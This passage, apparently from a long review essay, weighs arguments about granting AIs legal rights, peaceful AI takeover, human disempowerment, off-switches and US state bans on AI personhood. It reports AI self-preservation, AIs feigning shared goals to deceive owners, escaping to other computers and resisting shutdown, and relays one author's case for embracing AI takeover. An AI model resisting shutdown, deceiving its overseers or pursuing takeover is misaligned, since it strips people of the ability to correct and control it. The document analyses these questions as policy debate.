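When he made a similar argument in another online discussion, a commenter asked whether he was proposing to surrender in advance to whoever takes over, and joked that, if so, they would like all his stuff. The objection is fair. People who learn to care about whoever replaces them will be content with any replacement, so their contentment is little evidence that the replacement was good. The commenter thought it mattered more whether the AIs would care about people.

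Others doubted that a peaceful handover would happen by itself. One commenter thought AIs would earn too little to overtake people, who start with all the wealth. Barnett answered that AIs might earn more while they were still scarce. Another participant thought that if developers learned to make AIs loyal without making them less competitive, people could keep most of the world's capital, because their AIs would work to enrich them. So neither Barnett nor his critics can be certain that the human share of wealth will shrink.

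### How bad would extinction be?

Barnett says it would be an absolute disaster if AIs killed everyone now alive, but he does not think it would be as bad as an asteroid that destroyed all complex life, because the AIs could build a civilisation of their own. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he compares it to one generation dying and another taking over. He suspects that people who see a further, special loss in the end of humanity are favouring their own species.

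This affects how much risk he would accept. He would delay AI by a year to cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to cut it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year, so 600 million would be a better estimate. His conclusion still holds if we count only people alive today and assume that AI would save most of those who would otherwise die, because a one-point cut in the risk to eight billion people saves only 80 million lives on average. It would probably not hold if we also counted the loss of every later human generation.

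The comparison with generations leaves out that young people do not usually kill the old to take their place, and that parents have years to pass on what they care about. One of Barnett's readers objected that AIs would probably not care about the same things as people, so a universe run by AIs would be worse by human standards. Barnett replied that people disagree among themselves too, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see how arbitrary they sound. But North Americans share a great deal with everyone else, including love for their children and a dislike of pain, and the dispute is about whether AIs would share it too.

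### Would future humans be strangers too?

Hanson replies differently to people who fear that AIs would have the wrong values. He thinks future humans would probably have the wrong values too, at least by our standards.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument roughly as follows. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill, overthrow governments and take property, and more likely to have goals that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, so he concludes that the extra fear is just partiality towards one's own group.

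Hanson expects AIs to be fairly similar to us because developers will design them for roughly human jobs, and law and social pressure will restrain them as they do people. He also expects future humans to be quite different from us. Human values have changed enormously over the centuries, and he thinks most of that change came from competition, chance and new technology rather than careful reasoning.

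Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the economy will have humanlike values. He also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that the law would still protect people when AIs held most of the hard power. Much of the historical evidence supports this doubt. For example, the Cherokees' victory in the Supreme Court did not stop Georgia from taking their land.

Carlsmith takes Hanson's claim about future humans more seriously, but draws a different conclusion. He argues that if human values would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, anyone who cared about the future would have a reason to steer it more, not a reason to worry less about AIs.

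Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not make us more like them. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. Even beings that wanted to create as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had prevented their existence. A better test is whether the Greeks would have approved of our values after thinking it over. Aristotle defended slavery, but if someone could have persuaded him that it was wrong, he would have welcomed its abolition. Hanson can't easily argue that the Greeks would have approved, because he doubts that reasoning had much to do with how values changed.

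Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's unease about controlling what later generations value. He points out that choosing who will exist is not the same as brainwashing someone. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, and you divert it to a button that will create Bill, you have not damaged Sally's mind. But he admits that this defence works less well for today's AIs, because training one isn't much like creating a mind from scratch.

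Hanson's argument shows that keeping humans in charge would not guarantee a future we would like. But it is not a reason to give up the final say, because people who kept it could still reverse changes they came to regret.

### Is the handover disguised?

The charge of disguise can be written as a short argument:

1. The proposals predict or permit that people will lose control.
2. Their authors offer them to the public as protection for people.
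3. So the proposals hide a handover of power.

The word "permit" makes the opening premise too easy to satisfy. Keeping AIs as property also permits a loss of human control, since owners might approve whatever their AIs suggested. The premise is more interesting with "predict" instead. Barnett predicts a handover, and writes of "the inevitable transition to an AI-controlled world". Hanson expected people to have a comfortable but not central place. Assadi predicts that AIs will own most things, which is not quite the same as predicting that they will govern. Salib and Goldstein predict no peaceful handover. If their scheme failed because human work had become worthless, they would expect AIs to seize what people owned.

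These proposals offer people protection mostly against violence and theft. Guive Assadi presents property rights for AIs as a way to reduce the risk of a "violent robot revolution", and in his interview with Filan he defends the claim that AIs would not kill people or steal from them. Someone could accept all of this and still expect people to have no say in anything. Readers who take "safety" to include keeping control may think these proposals offer more than they do.

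Even if both premises were true of Barnett, it would not follow that he is disguising a handover to AIs, because he states the outcome openly. When a reader of *AI welfare vs. AI rights* asked what could go wrong, he replied that he has written a moral argument for "embracing peaceful AI takeover". He acknowledges that some people would call such a takeover horrible.

The weaker complaint that these proposals don't always make clear what role humans would keep has some force. Barnett made his practical and moral cases in separate posts, so someone could read about the reduced risk of violence without learning that he would also accept AI control. Assadi agreed to a picture of people living as rentiers while AIs did practically all the work, but only after Filan pressed him to describe the outcome. Anyone proposing AI rights as a safety measure ought to say in the same place how much influence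 they expect people to keep.

Barnett accuses critics of a similar fault. He says they sometimes show that people could lose influence in some broad sense, and then write as if they had shown that people would be miserable.

### Rich without influence, or poorer with a veto

Suppose in one country everyone is a millionaire with secure rights to their home, savings and private life, but AIs make every public decision without consulting people. In another, people own only 1 percent of the wealth, which is enough to live on, but no new law can pass without their consent.

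| Kind of replacement | Rich people with no influence | People with a veto and 1 percent of the wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller share of wealth | Probably | Yes |
| Loss of the final say | Yes | No, though they can only block changes |
| Loss of human values as a guide | Yes, unless AIs share them | Partly, since AIs choose what to propose |
| Extinction | No | No |

Barnett would probably accept the country of millionaires. It would have most of what Patel asks for, except a government that people could rely on to tax AIs for their benefit. Someone who mainly wanted a long, healthy life might well prefer it. But a parent who wanted their grandchildren to be able to change the rules would have lost that possibility, and money could not restore it.

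The millionaires' rights may also be less secure than they look. If people have no influence, their rights last only as long as the AIs want to respect them or are too afraid of one another to take them away. Assadi relies on this fear. If people had some other way to stop the AIs from changing the law, they would have influence after all.

The veto also has problems. If AIs outnumbered people a thousand to one, 0.1 percent of the population could block everyone else, which would give AIs an obvious grievance. People also could not use a veto to obtain anything new. And it might apply to only a small part of what AIs do. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) imagines people keeping most of Earth's resources while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. People would run Earth well enough but have no say in nearly everything else. Bales leaves open whether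 to call that disempowerment.

The millionaires have not been replaced as individuals, because they are alive and can do much as they like, but humanity as a group has been replaced, because it no longer governs. In the country with the veto, people are no longer the main owners of the economy, but they have kept their place in government.

### Can people be wronged if they are comfortable?

Bales distinguishes three ways AIs could disempower people. AIs dominate people by holding illegitimate power over them. They incapacitate people by taking away their ability to build good lives. They disenfranchise humanity if people no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. The millionaires are disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

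Bales mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is bad, and notes that the answer would depend on who lost power. A cruel dictator losing control is very different from a democracy losing it. But his account of domination helps explain how people could be wronged even if they lived comfortably.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person can be dominated by someone who never interferes with them but could do so at will, as a slave is dominated even by a kind master. Bales cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who applies this idea to AI and thinks we should want to avoid AIs having such power even if they never use it. On this view, AI rulers would wrong the millionaires by being able to take their homes at will, even if they never did.

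Not all power over others is domination. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who decides how a team trains, with the players' consent and for their good. But he thinks that someone who uses power over others for their own ends still dominates those people, even if those people happen to benefit. The benefit may outweigh the harm of being dominated, but it doesn't remove it. This is a problem for market integration, because its defenders expect AIs to respect people's rights out of self-interest. If those AIs also had power over people, Bales would probably count the arrangement as domination, however well people lived.

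*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) goes further. It describes a future in which people let an AGI decide what they eat, whom they date, which job they do and how they vote, until they become "happy slaves" whose lives have lost any coherent meaning. That may be true of people who give up every choice, but it is less convincing about the millionaires, who could still choose their friends, hobbies and work. Many people today take no part in politics and do not find their lives meaningless.

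A defender could add that one vote among 250 million hardly ever decides an election, so most people would barely notice losing theirs. But voters acting together can remove a bad government, and politicians know it. Without the vote, a millionaire whom the AIs treated unfairly could still complain, but no ruler would need the support of anyone who agreed.

It also matters whether people chose the handover and could undo it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith wants people to avoid losing control before they understand the possible futures well enough to choose wisely among them, including futures in which they share power with AIs. He does not base this case for keeping control on a deep human right to power over AIs. By this standard, it would be wrong for people to drift into a permanent handover, even if it would not be wrong to choose a similar one later,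 with better understanding.

Bales answers part of Barnett's moral argument with a related distinction between how to treat existing AIs and whether to create them. If a society of people and AIs already existed, it might be just for the AIs to have more influence, provided they mattered morally and far outnumbered people. That doesn't mean people should create such a society. Barnett's comparison with children is mostly about how to treat AIs that already exist, because parents can owe their children a great deal and still be free to decide how many to have.

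## Would refusing AIs legal rights leave people safer?

Refusing AIs legal rights would probably leave people safer for as long as people can switch AIs off without the AIs' cooperation. Once AIs can resist being switched off, refusing them rights would help much less and might make conflict more likely. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon AIs will be able to resist, and whether training can produce AIs that don't want to.

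### Keeping the power to switch AIs off

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, told the Guardian in December 2025 that demanding rights for AIs would be a huge mistake. He said models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments and that giving them rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety*, a reply to the interview, quotes these remarks.

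Salib and Goldstein start from similar evidence, including experiments in which models hid their goals or resisted attempts to change them. They draw the opposite conclusion, that people should give such an AI something to lose. The experiments can't settle which conclusion is right, because they don't test whether owning property would make a model stop resisting.

Refusing AIs legal rights has clear advantages while they are weak. An owner can delete an AI without a hearing, and the AI can't openly buy chips or weapons. But Salib and Goldstein point out that even without rights, a reasonably capable AI could gather resources by persuading people to help it or copying itself across the internet.

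Some critics want to go beyond refusing AIs rights and prevent any population of AIs that can copy itself, trade and support itself financially. Companies could still sell AIs that organise events or run a business process, provided those AIs followed human instructions and had no lasting aims of their own. Preventing self-supporting AI populations would do more to keep land and energy affordable than a ban on rights would, since AIs that people own can also multiply and use energy.

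These critics see little commercial reason to build fully independent AIs. That may be true, but companies want AIs that can work longer without supervision, and it may be hard to say when such an AI has become independent. The critics also expect some AIs to escape human control eventually, so their plan would mainly give people more time to enhance themselves.

### What American states have banned

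Twelve American states have considered bills against AI personhood since 2022, and four had passed them by September 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho acted first, in 2022, and North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023).

Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which took effect in May 2024, bars government bodies from granting or recognising personhood in AI, plants, weather and eight other categories. The definitions in the Utah Code (2024) cover the rights of companies as well as humans, so an AI there could not have even a company's legal status.

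Tennessee passed a narrower law, which says that the word "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software or machines. The vote was 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, and FastDemocracy, a bill tracker, dates the law to 28 April 2026. Oklahoma's House also passed a personhood bill. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that the bill had cleared a committee, but it was not among the four laws in force by September. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list and definitions.

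These laws change little for now, because AIs have no legal rights. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect will probably be to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* lists the sponsors' main motives as religious belief, keeping humans liable for harm, protecting children and, in the early bills, opposition to rights for nature. Preventing an AI takeover does not seem to have been a major aim.

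The laws also do little to keep people in control of companies. AI Frontiers notes that they leave open whether an AI may run a corporation. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would bar AIs from holding corporate office. The online analysis *Ohio House Bill 469* shows that the Ohio bill's definition of AI expressly includes superintelligence. But even under these bills, a human director could sign whatever an AI proposed.

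### Would AIs without rights have more reason to deceive?

Barnett argues against refusal in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects that before AIs are powerful enough for a coup, some will have goals that people don't share. Such an AI might try to escape to other computers or persuade people to free it. Meanwhile it would do best by pretending to share its owner's goals. If it could earn money and spend it on its own projects, it would have less reason to pretend.

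Barnett thinks people would lose little by making this offer if training worked, because an AI that truly wanted to help them could give them its earnings. He would also keep some controls on AIs, and does not see rights as a substitute for them.

A commenter compared the argument to stopping burglars from sneaking around by handing them the money. Whatever limits the law sets, an AI may have a reason to look for ways to break them. In the commenter's example, an AI secretly starts a pandemic to get richer.

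Barnett replied that people have different values too, and mostly live in peace. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that rational parties go to war because they fail to reach a bargain, not just because they want different things. The commenter answered that bargaining doesn't help with crimes that work only in secret. An AI that would profit from a pandemic may be unable to threaten one openly. If people did pay it not to start one, another AI could demand a larger ransom soon afterward.

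Suppose an AI could double its wealth by causing a pandemic, but had a 40 percent chance of getting caught and losing everything. On average, it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth. If the chance of getting caught were above 50 percent, it would lose wealth on average. An AI that owned nothing would have no wealth to lose, which supports Barnett. But property deters the crime only if the police are likely enough to catch the AI, and a superintelligence might be very hard to catch.

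The commenter's best point was that if developers can train AIs not to want to start pandemics, they can presumably train them not to want property either. Barnett's argument therefore matters most if training fails but leaves AIs with goals they can pursue well through lawful trade. Refusing AIs legal rights, by contrast, assumes that people can control the AIs whose training has failed.

| Situation | If people refuse rights | If people grant rights |
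|---|---|---|
| Training gives AIs goals that people share | Little danger | Little danger |
| Training fails, but people can easily switch AIs off | Little danger | Some danger, since AIs can build up wealth and allies |
| Training fails, and AIs can resist at some cost to themselves | Great danger, since AIs have little to lose | Less danger, if trade or fear of loss restrains AIs |
| Training fails, and AIs can win at almost no cost | Great danger | Great danger |

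The case for rights thus depends on a period in which AIs can resist but still have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein admit that people may not know exactly when this period is about to begin.

### Would refusal drive growth abroad?

Patel worries that if democracies make AI too hard to use, the fastest growth will move to a country with low taxes and no monitoring of AIs. Suppose such a country starts with 5 percent of the world economy and grows 20 percent a year, while the rest of the world grows 3 percent. It would have half the world economy in about 19 years. Patel thinks such a lead would be hard to reverse, because firms and know-how build up where growth happens.

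This is a good argument against keeping AIs out of the economy, but refusing them rights doesn't necessarily keep them out. A company in Utah can use AI without treating it as a person. Refusing AIs rights would drive growth abroad only if AIs worked much better when they could keep their earnings, as Salib and Goldstein believe, or if AIs could leave for countries that gave them rights.

Patel also points out that people start with the chips, the capital and most of the physical labour that early AIs would need, which gives people some room to refuse them rights. If the countries that controlled most of these resources refused together, AIs and their backers would have few good places to go.

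### Rights with an off-switch

Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that Bengio's objection is mistaken as a matter of law. They think the US government could still require AIs to have an off-switch even if those AIs qualified as persons. They take no position on whether anyone should build such AIs, though they allow that a ban may well be the first choice.

They see no special problem with AIs that have the legal status of a company, because governments can already dissolve companies. But dissolving a company ends only its legal existence. Its software can keep running, so somebody would still need control of the computers to shut it down.

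The legal problem is harder if an AI is a person in the way a human is. Alexander and Simon assume that such an AI would have a right to go on existing. They distinguish a kill-switch, which destroys the AI, from an off-switch, which stops it but saves its current state and its weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that it can be restarted where it left off. Suspension would therefore restrict the AI's liberty without ending its existence, much as quarantine does to a person, except that a suspended AI would not suffer or age. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

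In the proposed scheme, a trusted AI without rights of its own watches the other AIs and immediately suspends any that shows signs of danger. A board of humans and AIs then reviews the case, and an agent the suspended AI chose in advance speaks for it. The government might have to justify the suspension again at regular intervals. Permanently deleting an AI would require a trial.

Giving AIs legal rights could make them less likely to resist. Suppose an AI that wants to survive has a 20 percent chance of resisting successfully, and people will delete it if it fails. If they plan to delete it anyway, it should resist. But if they plan to suspend it, and it is 90 percent sure that someone will restart it, it should accept the suspension.

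But an AI might not be that confident. Alexander and Simon would allow mandatory retraining, and an AI that wants to find prime numbers would gain little from being retrained to pursue a different goal. The AI on guard would also have to detect and stop AIs that might be cleverer than it.

The scheme might also leave out the most dangerous AIs. Alexander and Simon suggest that an AI should count as a person only if it is strongly inclined to act morally and can keep promises. AIs that nobody could align would probably not qualify. The law would therefore let people install off-switches in them, which these AIs would presumably resist. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is meant for AIs whose goals conflict with ours, but many of those AIs would get no protection under Alexander and Simon's scheme.

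### Rights with duties

Salib and Goldstein think rights would make it easier to impose duties on AIs, because a court can fine an AI that owns something or bar it from certain kinds of business. Ordinary damages would not be enough, because an AI that secretly made itself smarter might not have harmed anyone yet. They would instead base the penalty on how far the breach helped the AI towards becoming ungovernable.

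Penalties would have to be large to deter AIs from breaking the rules. If a breach were worth $10 million to an AI and inspectors caught one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $100 million. An AI with only $20 million could not pay that, so the court would need another penalty, such as suspension. Fines would deter richer AIs more easily, but those AIs could also do more damage if they broke the rules.

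Salib and Goldstein note that even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would make attacking people riskier for AIs.

### When to grant rights, and whether people could take them back

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AIs rights too early than too late. They think people could still regulate weak AIs that had rights, and that changing the law takes too long to leave until the last moment.

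Salib and Goldstein expect people to override AIs' legal rights if AIs try to take over and fail. But the slower kinds of decline might never provoke that reaction. If a land tax rose by two percentage points a year, or people's share of the stock market shrank a little each year, there might be no single event that persuaded everyone to act.

Rights are also hard to make both reversible and believable. If people could easily cancel them, AIs would have reason to prepare for that, but if people could not, a mistake would be permanent. A fixed expiry date would be even worse, because both sides would know when the rights were going to end and might attack before then. Taking rights only from AIs that broke the rules would give the others less to fear.

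People might have only a short time to withdraw AIs' legal rights. Suppose AIs begin with a thousandth as much wealth as people, and the ratio doubles every year. They would own about 3 percent of all wealth after five years and about half after ten. People could probably still withdraw the rights after five years, but after ten they might have to fight to do so.

Waiting to give AIs rights helps only with dangers that begin when AIs get them, such as AIs' growing wealth and votes. Those dangers are a reason to wait if people expect the shared order to decay and can't undo it. But people will lose their value as workers and allies as AIs improve, whether or not AIs have rights. Against that danger, waiting only leaves less time for AIs to build up savings that depend on human law while they and people still need each other.

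It would therefore make sense to start early but small. Lawmakers could let a few AIs hold limited sums and make enforceable contracts, while denying them votes and large landholdings. AI Frontiers favours small trials and bans on particular rights over a general ban, though it says today's language models should probably not have personhood. Utah would have to change its law to run such a trial. People should also secure any lasting protections they want, such as a veto over new laws or shares in AI companies, before AIs own much, because securing them later might require the AIs' agreement.
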